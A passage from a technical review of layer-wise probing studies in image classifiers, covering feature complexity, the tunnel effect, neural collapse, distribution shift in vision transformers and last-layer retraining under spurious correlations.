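Here the d's are the directions, which are the same for every image, and each z is the non-negative amount of one direction in image x. For example, a direction might represent grass, with a high z for a photograph of a meadow and a z of zero for one of a kitchen. The rebuilt activations led to the same predictions as the originals in over 99% of cases, so the 10,000 features capture nearly everything the classifier uses.

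Next, Fel and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict each z from the activations at each layer, using 20,000 validation images. Because z is a number and not a class, they used a form of linear regression. The usable information then has a simple formula:

I_V = Var(z) × R²,

where R² is the share of the variation in z that the probe explains. The features vary by roughly one unit, so I_V is close to R². The complexity K is one minus the average of I_V over all the layers.

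Suppose a network has 16 blocks of layers. If a probe explains 90% of a feature's variation after every block, then K = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it explains nothing after the first 12 blocks and 80% after each of the last four, the average is 0.2 and K = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A high K means a feature becomes readable only late in the network. The sentence beneath the formula in the paper says the opposite, but the formula and the appendix both show that high means late.

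K depends on both the feature and how the network arranges its information. If a layer temporarily stores a simple feature in a nonlinear format, the probe misses it there and K comes out too high. Fel and colleagues think this happens early in training, when the network computes some features in a more roundabout way than necessary.

### Where complex features form and how much they matter

Simple and complex features took different routes through the network. Each block of a ResNet adds a correction to its input:

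output = input + g(input).

The first term is the residual connection, which passes the input on unchanged, and g stands for the layers inside the block. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. After the third block, the activations passed along the residual connections carried nearly all the information about the simple features. Complex features built up gradually through both the residual connections and the layers inside the blocks.

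A simple feature has a good chance of surviving in a ResNet because residual connections carry it forward unless what a later block adds cancels or obscures it. AlexNet has no residual connections, so each layer has to recompute a feature to keep it. That might make features easier to lose in AlexNet, but none of these studies tested this by training matched networks with and without residual connections.

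Complex features also tended to appear later in training. Fel and colleagues saved the network after each pass through the data and tested how well a linear probe on its penultimate layer could predict the final version of each feature. The complexity of a feature correlated at about 0.5 with how late it became readable.

The researchers then measured each feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to the score of the predicted class. This is easy to calculate because the final classifier is linear, so a feature contributes its value multiplied by a fixed weight. At the end of training, complex features generally contributed less than simple ones, a pattern that was absent after the first pass through the data.

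Each complex feature contributes little, but there are many of them, and the network's accuracy dropped noticeably as Fel and colleagues removed more and more of the most complex ones. Complex features were also more fragile than simpler ones. Small amounts of noise in the image changed their values more, and they were harder to recover when some of the layer's activations were hidden.

The most important 1% of features became simpler during training because probes could read them from earlier and earlier layers, while average complexity across all features rose quickly and then levelled off. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, in which the most useful material settles near the bottom. However, they extracted a new set of features after each training pass, so they did not track individual features. Important features may have moved to earlier layers, or simple features may have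 replaced complex ones in the top 1%. Features that occur in many images also score higher on this measure of importance, which could explain part of the trend.

These results apply only to features still present at the end of the network, because that is where the features were extracted. The study can show how those features formed, but not how many others disappeared or whether those were mostly simple or complex. K would not reveal a disappearance in any case, because it is an average that doesn't depend on the order of the layers. A feature readable only in the first half of the network would get the same score as one readable only in the second half. Counting suppressed features would require extracting features from an early or middle layer and probing the later layers for them, both before and after training.

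### Distance and boundaries in a vision transformer

Most of these results come from convolutional networks designed before 2017. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a newer design, the vision transformer, for two properties that its training labels don't include. The network, ViT-B/16, learned to sort ImageNet photographs into about 21,000 classes. It cuts each image into 196 square patches and represents each patch as 768 numbers. Twelve blocks then update these numbers, each using attention to pass information between patches.

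One set of probes predicted whether a patch contained the boundary of an object. Another predicted the average distance between the camera and what a patch showed in photographs of indoor scenes. (Computer vision researchers call this distance "depth", which is unrelated to the depth of a layer.) The boundary score is average precision, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.34. Sanghavi ran the same probes on a network with random weights.

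| Layer | Boundaries, trained | Boundaries, untrained | Error in distance, trained | Error in distance, untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (before the first block) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 m | 1.20 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 m | 1.11 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 m | 1.12 m |
| 12 (last) | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 m | 1.09 m |

Boundaries and distance were both easiest to read in the middle of the network and harder to read at the end. Distance was probably about equally readable from layer 5 to layer 8, since linear probes for it did equally well at those two layers. The evidence is therefore thin for the delay in Sanghavi's hierarchy, in which boundaries peak at layer 5 and distance peaks at layer 8.

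At the final layer, linear probes still read boundaries and distance slightly better from the trained network than from the untrained one. This supports a milder conclusion than Sanghavi's claim that both signals collapse there. By this measure, training made both properties easier to read at every layer in the table, though the later blocks undid much of the gain. For boundaries, probing only the last layer would have missed almost all of the gain.

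The probe on the untrained network probably estimates distance from each patch's position, which the network receives as a code. In indoor photographs, the bottom of the picture usually shows things closer to the camera than the top does, so position alone is enough for a reasonable guess.

The result at the last layer reverses with a nonlinear probe, whose error was 1.26 metres on the trained network and 1.17 metres on the untrained one. This would count as suppression, but the nonlinear probe also did worse than the linear probe on the same activations, despite having over 250 times as many adjustable weights. Sanghavi attributes this to overfitting, which is plausible with only 675 training photographs. We therefore can't tell from the nonlinear probe whether the last layers lose information about distance or only change its format.

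The network's design may account for part of the decline. A standard vision transformer classifies the image from an extra list of numbers, the class token, which collects information from the patches. Sanghavi left this token out to study individual patches. The network doesn't use the patches after the last block, so training doesn't directly favor keeping distance readable there or removing it. The decline could be a side effect of training that block's weights for the class token. This can't explain a decline before the last block, where the patches still influence the classification.

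Sanghavi also tested whether the network simply carries distance forward from block to block. The experiment took pairs of images with very different distances and replaced the component of one image's activations along the probe's direction with the other image's component. After a swap at layer 8, probes detected 76% of the change at layer 9 but only 18% at layer 12. After a swap at layer 1, they detected 12% one layer later. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer. Alternatively, each layer's probe may read a different direction, so a change could persist in the activations while later probes detect less and less of it.

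## Transfer tests: what the last layers lose about unfamiliar classes

To probe for shape, silhouettes or distance, researchers first had to think of the feature and label it. A transfer test instead uses the labels of another set of classes. The experimenter trains a network on one set, freezes it, and fits linear probes at every layer to tell apart classes it wasn't trained on. For instance, a network trained on CIFAR-10 learns to recognise ten classes, such as cats, frogs, ships and trucks, and telling roses from tulips doesn't help with that task. If probes separate roses from tulips well at a middle layer but badly at the penultimate one, the later layers have made that distinction harder to read.

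Such a fall is a decline with depth, but most of the studies below lack the untrained baseline needed to tell whether it is also suppression. Some of them compare the same architecture after different kinds of training. If the fall is much steeper after one kind than another, the architecture alone can't explain it.

### The tunnel effect

In many image classifiers, probes for the network's own classes stop improving long before the last layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Tunnel Effect* for fully connected networks, ResNets and VGG networks (an older convolutional design without residual connections), all classifying 32-by-32-pixel images. For each network, they found the first layer at which a probe reaches 95% of the final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the rest the tunnel.

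| Network | Training data | Layer where a probe reaches 95% of final accuracy | Share of the network's depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 31% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 36% |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 42% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 58% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 85% |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 different classes. The tunnel's boundary is sharp in VGG-19, where raising the threshold to 98% gives the same layers. It is less clear in ResNet-34, where the stricter threshold moves the start of the CIFAR-10 tunnel from layer 20 to layer 29.

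Masarczyk and colleagues then fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes to the networks trained on CIFAR-10. The probes became less accurate in the tunnel, and in most of the experiments the best layer for these unfamiliar classes was the last one before the tunnel. Accuracy also fell in the tunnel for several other image collections. It fell least for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. This fits the idea that the tunnel mainly weakens distinctions the training task doesn't need.

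In a related experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, after which it had largely forgotten the first five. A new linear classifier fitted at the end of the extractor still identified the first five classes with 74.4% accuracy, where chance is 20%. When the activations also passed through tunnel layers from the first stage of training, a new classifier reached only 56.1%, even though those layers had been trained on the same five classes.

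Keeping the original network's extractor but using the second stage's tunnel barely changed accuracy on the first task, which went from 92.0% to 92.5%. But the tunnel layers had learned something, because accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers reset them to their initial weights.

Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels. The difference was largest for ResNet-34 on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten classes. The tunnel began at layer 17 when the network was trained on all ten classes and at layer 9 when it was trained on only three or five. In VGG-19, the start moved by at most one layer. Adding layers also lengthened the tunnel. In fully connected networks, it began at the fourth layer no matter how many layers followed, so the task may need only a fixed number of layers.

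### Rank and neural collapse

Masarczyk and colleagues also measured the rank of each layer's representation, roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. They counted the directions whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19, the rank falls across the tunnel's layers to about ten, the number of classes. ResNet-34 keeps a higher rank, with a spike at layer 29. Training produced the low rank in VGG-19's deep layers, which emerged during the first 75 steps.

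Ten classes need very few dimensions, because their averages span at most nine. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described an extreme form of this compression called neural collapse, in which the activation vectors of all examples of a class converge to the class average. VGG-19 moves toward this state through its tunnel, as the spread within each class shrinks and the class averages move apart. Theorists have proved a similar result for deep linear networks.

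Complete collapse would erase every difference between members of a class. If all photographs of trucks produced identical activations, no decoder, linear or nonlinear, could distinguish a red truck from a blue one or detect which way a truck was facing. A decoder could only predict what is typical of trucks.

Collapse concerns the classes in the training data, so its effect on unfamiliar classes is less obvious. How well a probe can tell unfamiliar classes apart depends on how the network distributes them among the points for the familiar ones. If a collapsed network sends every bus and every tram to the point for trucks, no probe can distinguish buses from trams. But if it sends 80% of tractors to the truck point and 20% to the ship point, and does the reverse with whales, a probe can tell tractors from whales with 80% accuracy.

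Collapse is usually incomplete in real networks. For example, Gilboa and Gur-Ari's wide digit classifier still separated 7s with a crossbar from plain 7s in its penultimate layer.

A low rank is also weaker evidence of lost information than collapse would be. The rank excludes any direction whose standard deviation is less than about 3% of the largest, but a probe with large enough weights can read a weak feature if there is little noise. Masarczyk and colleagues trained every probe for 30 passes at the same learning rate, which may not have been enough for the weights to grow that large. Part of the fall in probe accuracy in the tunnel could therefore come from features that had become weak but were still readable.

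### How general the effect is

The original experiments used small images and at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks to find out which conditions produce a tunnel. Most learned ImageNet-100, which contains 100 ImageNet classes, and the rest learned CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The researchers probed every layer of each network for the classes of eight other datasets, including bird species, aircraft models and flowers.

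They did not use the 95% threshold, because probes for unfamiliar classes can start to decline before those for familiar classes level off. In one 17-layer VGG variant, the decline began at layer 9, while the threshold would have placed the start of the tunnel at layer 14. Harun and colleagues instead calculated how much of the best accuracy remains at the end:

r = 100 × a_p / a_m,

where a_m is a probe's accuracy at the best layer for the unfamiliar classes and a_p its accuracy at the penultimate layer. They call a tunnel strong if r is below 80%. By this standard, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, 13 had medium ones and 8 had weak ones. In the remaining 4, r was at least 95%, which they count as negligible.

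The table shows how r changed in paired comparisons. The effect size is Cliff's delta, the probability that a random result from one group is higher than a random result from the other, minus the probability of the reverse. The table gives its absolute value. Zero means neither group tends to score higher, one means the groups don't overlap, and Harun and colleagues call values of 0.474 or more large.

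| Change | r before | r after | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 10 training classes to 100 (CIFAR) | 35.8% | 73.4% | 0.758 |
| From an 11-layer VGG variant to ResNet-34 | 87.2% | 62.8% | 0.680 |
| From 11 layers to 17 (VGG variants) | 89.2% | 69.4% | 0.539 |
| No pooling in the first two stages (VGG variants) | 64.9% | 84.4% | 0.531 |
| Random cropping and mirroring of training images | 64.3% | 78.4% | 0.370 |
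| From 3-by-3 filters in the first layer to 7-by-7 | 76.7% | 66.7% | 0.306 |

The first row is the best evidence that training contributes to the decline, because it compares the same architectures trained on the same number of images of the same size. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different images, but Harun and colleagues found the same trend within ImageNet-100. When they kept the number of training images at 10,000 and raised the number of classes from 10 to 100, the tunnel became much weaker. Varying the number of images per class from 100 to 700 mattered much less. Adding classes probably weakens the tunnel because the network has to make finer distinctions to separate them, and more of these distinctions also help with classes it has never seen.

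When Harun and colleagues analysed all the variables together, the number of classes had the largest influence on r, and the choice between a convolutional network and a vision transformer had the least. The number of parameters played a minor role, although Masarczyk and colleagues had suspected that tunnels arise because networks have far more parameters than they need. The comparison with ResNet-34 seems to support their suspicion, since that network has over twice as many parameters per training image as the VGG variant. But ResNet-34 is also deeper, has larger filters in its first layer and uses residual connections.

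Larger images weakened the tunnel only slightly on average. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 64 by 64 had no measurable effect on r (effect size 0.002), and going to 224 by 224 had a small one (0.198). But the trend differed between networks. Without cropping and mirroring, a ResNet-18 retained 41.3% of its best accuracy with the smallest images and 80.8% with the largest, whereas a small vision transformer fell from 95.3% to 63.6%.

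A high r does not always mean a better representation, because r is a ratio. It can be high simply because the network's earlier layers made little readable, so the last layers had little to lose. With cropping and mirroring, the same small transformer retained 95.9% of its best accuracy on the smallest images and 93.3% on the largest, but its average accuracy on unfamiliar classes was only 32.6% with the smallest images, compared with 45.8% with the largest.

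Harun and colleagues repeated the experiment with two successive tasks, using a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. This time the tunnel was specific to its task. On small images, replacing the first task's tunnel with the second's cut accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6%. After the network had learned the second task, fine-tuning also recovered more of the first task with the original tunnel (51.4%) than without it (45.6%), the opposite of what Masarczyk and colleagues had found.

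Harun and colleagues probed eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes or on the same images without labels. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. Hermann and Lampinen's networks learned only seven classes of coloured shapes. If the number of classes matters as much for coloured shapes as for photographs, their experiments may show more suppression than a network trained on ImageNet would.

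### Unfamiliar images in transformers

Two studies from 2026 attribute the decline in late layers mainly to distribution shift, a difference between a network's training data and its test data. *Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues, March 2026) probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The last layers did well on photographs of flowers, but the middle layers did better than the last ones on CIFAR-10 images with heavy speckle noise.

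The researchers then fine-tuned the network on each dataset, continuing its training with the new labels. Probe accuracy now rose all the way to the last layer. They concluded that distribution shift is "the primary cause" of the decline.

The fine-tuned networks show that the architecture doesn't force late layers to get worse. But fine-tuning makes the new classes the target feature, and probes for a target feature normally improve with depth, so we would expect the same result if the late layers had discarded what the original task didn't need.

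The noisy images are better evidence for distribution shift because they differ from the clean ones only in appearance. They show the same ten classes, so the network needs the same distinctions for both. The probes had fewer training examples for the noisy images (8,000 instead of 50,000), which could explain part of the difference in results. Pictures of unfamiliar classes usually look different from the training images too, so in any transfer test, a late decline may come from the unfamiliar appearance as well as from distinctions the network had no use for.

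Similarly, Uselis and Oh (2025) found in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* that, under distribution shift, probes consistently did better on the layer before the penultimate one than on the penultimate layer. The best layer varied between datasets, and on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, even earlier layers also beat the penultimate one.

In November, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 15 vision transformers and 18 datasets in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They measured how much more accurate a probe is at the best place in the network than at the final output. Among models with 307 million parameters, the average gain was 4.4 percentage points for the one trained on class labels, and between 1.7 and 2.4 points for three newer models trained in other ways. These figures are somewhat too high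 because the researchers picked the best place by its test accuracy.

The gain was larger for datasets that were harder to transfer to, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of difficulty, which is the average error of a probe on the final output. A probe that already gets 99.6% of flowers right can gain at most 0.4 points. Odonnat and colleagues now call the link observational and not causal, because their models differ in architecture, training method and data.

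They also trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the layer where probes worked best moved closer to the input. A late layer could do badly here because corruption shifts its activations across the boundary the probe learned from clean images, even if a new probe trained on corrupted images could still separate the classes.

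### Inside the last block

Researchers usually probe a transformer block at its output, but the November study also probed seven points inside each block. After the attention step, a block processes each patch separately in a feedforward network. In the 307-million-parameter model trained on class labels, a linear layer expands each patch's 1,024 numbers to 4,096, a nonlinear activation function transforms them, and a second linear layer reduces them back to 1,024. The block adds the result to the residual stream, the list of numbers that residual connections carry from block to block.

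Act@100 refers to the values just after the activation function in the last block, at 100% of the network's depth. The study calls the network's final output RC2@100. Probes were more accurate at Act@100 than at RC2@100 in 63.7% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset.

Where Act@100 does better, the classes have remained readable almost to the end of the network. Only the second linear layer and the addition to the residual stream follow. The linear layer can't make anything newly readable to a linear probe, and going from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 it has to discard at least 3,072 directions. Accuracy therefore drops at the end of the last block, which is hard to reconcile with a gradual erasure over many late layers. But because the residual stream bypasses the feedforward network, the output could still contain the information in a form that a linear probe can't use.

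Act@100 may also have an advantage because it gives the probe more values. To check this, Odonnat and colleagues probed the same number of values just before the activation function. These probes did worse than those at either Act@100 or the final output, so the researchers concluded that the number of values alone can't explain the gain.

This control is weaker than it looks in models with an ordinary feedforward network, because the 4,096 values before the activation function are a linear function of only 1,024 numbers and so vary in at most 1,024 directions. After the activation function, they can vary in more directions. Random ReLU networks show that a wide nonlinear layer can make classes easier to separate without any training, so some of the advantage of Act@100 might remain if the feedforward layers of the last block had random weights.

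The pattern also depends on the model. In the 86-million-parameter version of the transformer trained on class labels, average accuracy was 61.8% at the final output and 55.2% at Act@100. The March study, which used a network of this size, likewise found that readings after the activation function were best in the middle layers under strong distribution shift but became much worse in the last layers.

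### A class is a bundle of features

Roses and tulips differ in colour, petal shape and texture, and often in their surroundings. A probe that separates them can use any of these features, so we can't tell from its accuracy which ones a layer still encodes. A fall from 70% to 60% could mean that one feature has become unreadable or that all of them have become slightly harder to read. If colour is enough to tell the flowers apart, accuracy could stay the same even after petal shape became unreadable. Transfer tests therefore can't establish whether simple or complex features disappear first.

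The studies of 2023 and 2024 also relied on linear probes, so they can't distinguish lost information from information in a different format. A probe's score at one layer also reflects all the layers before it, so it doesn't isolate that layer's effect. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses the second problem by training a decoder to reconstruct each layer's input from its output, patch by patch. The method needs no class labels, and any loss it finds comes from a single layer. However, it measures how much of the input survives overall, which may reveal little about a particular feature such as the shape of a petal.

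## Retraining experiments: does an ignored feature survive?

Shah and colleagues' networks classified each image by its digit, regardless of the vehicle below it. This behavior doesn't show whether a network lacks the harder feature or has it but doesn't use it. Retraining experiments can help distinguish these cases. The experimenter keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last layer on data where the easy feature no longer helps predict the class.

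### A probe that becomes the classifier

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, start with a network trained in the ordinary way on data with a spurious correlation. They freeze it, discard its final linear classifier, and fit a new one to the penultimate layer's activations, using a smaller set of images in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

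The new classifier is a linear probe for the core feature. Experimenters normally discard a probe after measuring its accuracy, but this one becomes the network's final layer. Its accuracy therefore measures both how readable the core feature is in the penultimate layer and how well the repaired network performs.

As in Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, balanced images keep the probe from scoring well by using the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also penalize the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and they average ten classifiers fitted to different balanced subsets.

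They judge the result by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the network does worst. Average accuracy can hide reliance on the spurious feature. If that feature matches the label in 95% of images, a network that uses nothing else is right 95% of the time but always wrong when the two disagree.

### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds is a set of composite images, each showing a bird from one photograph against a background from another. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background, water or land, matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and the rarest combination of bird and background has only 56. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of this data, starting from weights trained on ImageNet. They tested each network on the usual composites and on the same birds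 against plain grey.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, usual test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Before any refitting, the classifier trained on images whose background always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. This rose to 94% when the background was removed. The bird therefore did affect this network's output, so it is not strictly an ignored feature.

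Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. For example, if a duck adds 2 points to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3, the network classifies a duck in a forest as a landbird, but a duck on a grey background as a waterbird.

The last row of the table shows that low worst-group accuracy does not always mean a network has learned to associate water with waterbirds. The network trained only on grey backgrounds could not have learned this association, but its worst-group accuracy on the usual images was about as low as that of the network trained on the 95% version. An unfamiliar, cluttered background can apparently confuse a network that has not learned to rely on it.

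Refitting the final layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss, reached 91.4%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% after refitting, because the background is a useful clue when it matches the bird in most images. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the person's gender is the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

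Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether methods like group DRO produce better representations than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Refitting the final layer changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no such method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after both were refitted. Group DRO's benefit seems to come mostly from better weights in the final layer.

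### How much comes from ImageNet

A network pretrained on ImageNet can already recognise many birds. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a final layer, and got 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. ConvNeXt, a larger and newer convolutional network, reached 94.0% with the same method and 94.3% after training on Waterbirds. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds were also classes in ConvNeXt's pretraining data. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor primary test of what a network learns when a spurious correlation is present.

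Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random weights instead of pretrained ones. Its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and refitting raised this to only 53.9%, close to the 50% that guessing would give. The network may have suppressed information about the bird or never learned it. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, which may be too few to learn it from. On CelebA, refitting a network trained from random weights gave 85.0%, so pretraining is not always necessary.

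In the pretrained Waterbirds networks, then, the core feature survived training more than it emerged from it.

### When the easy feature is perfectly reliable

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a small ResNet, starting from random weights, on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half always showed the spurious feature, a handwritten 0 or 1. The lower half showed the core feature, which was another digit (7 or 9), a piece of clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck).

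When the upper digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a refitted final layer read the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the lower half alone, even for the vehicles. When the upper digit always matched, all three networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0% before refitting. Refitting gave high accuracy for the digits and the clothing, but not for the vehicles.

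A control experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues changes the meaning of the clothing result. They trained a network on the upper digits alone and then fitted a final layer to read the lower half. This network had not been trained on coats or dresses, but it reached 92.1% on the clothing, because the two are different enough for handwriting filters to separate them. It reached 61.4% on the vehicles. Both scores were about the same as those of the network trained on both halves. Only on the lower digits did the network trained on both halves do clearly better, with 99% against 92.5%. The experiment therefore shows that, when the easy feature was perfectly reliable, the network learned something about the core feature only when that feature was another digit.

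In an experiment with coloured digits, recovery depended on how reliable the easy feature was. A small convolutional network had to sort digits into five classes, each with its own colour in most of the training images.

| How often the colour matched the class | Worst-group accuracy | After refitting the final layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
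| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5% accuracy. Up to a match of 95%, refitting the final layer almost restores that accuracy, so nearly all the damage is in that layer. Above 95%, the digit's shape also becomes harder to read from the penultimate layer, but accuracy stays well above the 20% expected from guessing among five classes.

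### Do these results contradict the evidence of suppression?

In their introduction, Kirichenko and colleagues describe their findings as contrary to those of Hermann and Lampinen. Later in the paper, they write that their results add to Hermann and Lampinen's observations. The second description is more accurate.

One source of confusion is that studies compare a feature's readability with different baselines. Hermann and Lampinen call a feature suppressed if it is less readable than before training. Kirichenko and colleagues call a feature learned if a probe reads it nearly as well as a network trained on that feature alone. The same feature can therefore be both suppressed and learned. If the core feature is 92% decodable after training, it counts as suppressed if it was 97% decodable before training, but not if it was 60% decodable.

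Kirichenko and colleagues tested networks before training on the target data, starting from ImageNet weights rather than random ones. Fitting a final layer to the ImageNet network gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.1% on CelebA. After training on the target data, the figures were 92.9% and 88.3%, so training made the core feature more readable in both cases.

The two groups also measured features with opposite roles. In most of Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments with a partial correlation, the suppressed feature was the less reliable one, such as a colour that matched the shape only half the time. Kirichenko and colleagues measured the core feature, which was fully reliable in their experiments. Hermann and Lampinen's suppressed feature should instead be compared with the spurious feature. Izmailov and colleagues measured how well probes could read the spurious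 feature before and after training on the target data. On CelebA, where that feature is gender, it became less readable in many of their networks, but there was no consistent trend on Waterbirds or a set of satellite images.

The CelebA result fits Hermann and Lampinen's curve quite well. Nearly all blond people in the dataset are women, but so are about half of the people who aren't blond. A classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on only about 55% of the images. Gender alone therefore predicts blond hair only weakly, and Hermann and Lampinen found that training generally suppressed weakly predictive features or left them unchanged.

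Refitting the final layer also can't detect suppression that occurs only in earlier layers. When Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on data where colour and shape were redundant, shape became less decodable than in the untrained network in two earlier layers, but not in the penultimate one. Uselis and Oh found that refitting the final layer can miss information that is easier to read from layers before the penultimate one.

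Kirichenko and colleagues' own experiment shows that a network's preference for texture over shape can depend heavily on its earlier layers, as well as on the weights of its final layer. When the two cues conflicted, 21.4% of an ordinary ResNet-50's answers followed the shape. Refitting the final layer on ImageNet photographs redrawn in other textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

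Hermann and Lampinen's XOR result is harder to reconcile, because the XOR became hard to read even in some cases where it was the more reliable feature. So a network sometimes fails to represent the more reliable feature, and it would be useful to know under what conditions this happens.

### Noise in the core feature

In the benchmarks so far, the core feature always gave the correct label. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, studied what happens when it doesn't. Their theory uses a linear network with two layers. The label equals a core signal plus noise with standard deviation η_core. In the training data, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise with standard deviation η_spu. The prediction that minimises the training loss gives the core feature a share

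α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight and the spurious feature the rest. If η_core is 1 and η_spu is 2, the core feature gets 80%. If the values are the other way round, it gets 20%.

In the new environment, the spurious feature has no relation to the label and is pure noise. If the network has mixed both features into a single activation, the refitted layer can only rescale the mixture. With a core share of 20%, it would have to multiply the activation by five to restore the core signal, which would multiply the spurious noise as well. Ye and colleagues prove that when the core noise is the smaller of the two, the error after refitting approaches at most

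1 + η_core² / η_spu²

times the lowest possible error, or 1.25 times in the first example. When the core noise is larger, the error stays above the lowest possible value however long training lasts, and the gap can grow with the ratio of the noises.

To test this on images, Ye and colleagues flipped some of the labels, which makes the core feature less reliable. They started from ImageNet weights, refitted the final layer before and after training on the target data, and compared the results. On stacked images, training improved the refitted accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core feature was less noisy than the digit. As the core feature became noisier relative to the digit, the gain turned into a loss of up to 12 points. On Waterbirds, where the background is wrong 5% of the time, training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points with correct labels, but already reduced it with 6%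 of the labels flipped, and reduced it by 5.5 points with 10% flipped. On CelebA, the gain only shrank, from 2.5 points to 0.5.

The baseline is again a pretrained network, so these losses show that a network can lose some of what an earlier task taught it. They resemble suppression of a core feature in that training on the target task made the feature harder to read. Keeping the earlier features prevents most of the loss. Ye and colleagues froze the strongest directions of variation in the pretrained features, used them for a quarter of the final representation, and trained the rest. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, worst-group accuracy after refitting was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training.

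The noise condition alone can't explain Hermann and Lampinen's XOR result, because their network sometimes relied more on the easy feature even when it was noisier. Ye and colleagues' theory treats both features as linear, so it leaves out the difference in complexity.

### A slower start for the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used strings of bits to examine the effect of feature complexity. The core feature was a parity of several bits that always gave the correct label. The spurious feature was usually a parity of fewer bits and agreed with the label with probability λ. They trained small networks on a constant supply of new examples and recorded how long the core feature took to emerge.

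Simpler spurious features and stronger correlations delayed learning of the core feature more, and the delay increased suddenly above a certain correlation strength. Even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one slowed learning considerably. But the networks eventually learned the core feature, even at λ = 0.99.

A short calculation shows where the delay comes from. Each training example changes the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. Suppose the network has learned the spurious feature and nothing else, and gives a probability of λ to the label that this feature suggests. For the share λ of examples where the feature is right, the remaining error is 1 − λ. For the share 1 − λ where it is wrong, the error is λ. The average is 2λ(1 − λ). Without a spurious feature, the network would begin by giving each label a probability of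 one half, for an average error of ½. The training signal for the core feature is therefore

4λ(1 − λ)

times as strong as it would otherwise be. This is 36% at λ = 0.9, 19% at 0.95 and 4% at 0.99. At λ = 1 it is zero, which fits the failure to learn the vehicle when the digit was perfectly reliable. A simpler spurious feature reaches this stage sooner, so the core feature spends more of its training time with a weak signal.

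A network with unlimited data and time can make up for a weak signal. Hermann and Lampinen's network had only 256 examples. Once a network fits them all by using the easy feature and memorising the exceptions, it has little left to learn from. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that a slower start led to worse results when data were limited.

They also offer an explanation for why refitting works. The hidden units in their networks split into two groups, one responding to the bits of the core feature and the other to the bits of the spurious feature. A refitted final layer can reduce the weights on the second group without affecting the first. In image networks, where units are harder to label, they fitted one final layer to each feature and found that few units had large weights in both.

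The spurious units usually remained after the network had learned the core feature. Probes could still read the spurious feature after long training when λ was high, but when λ was around 0.6, the feature gradually became less readable as the core feature replaced it. Hermann and Lampinen's training curve for an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.65 has the same shape.

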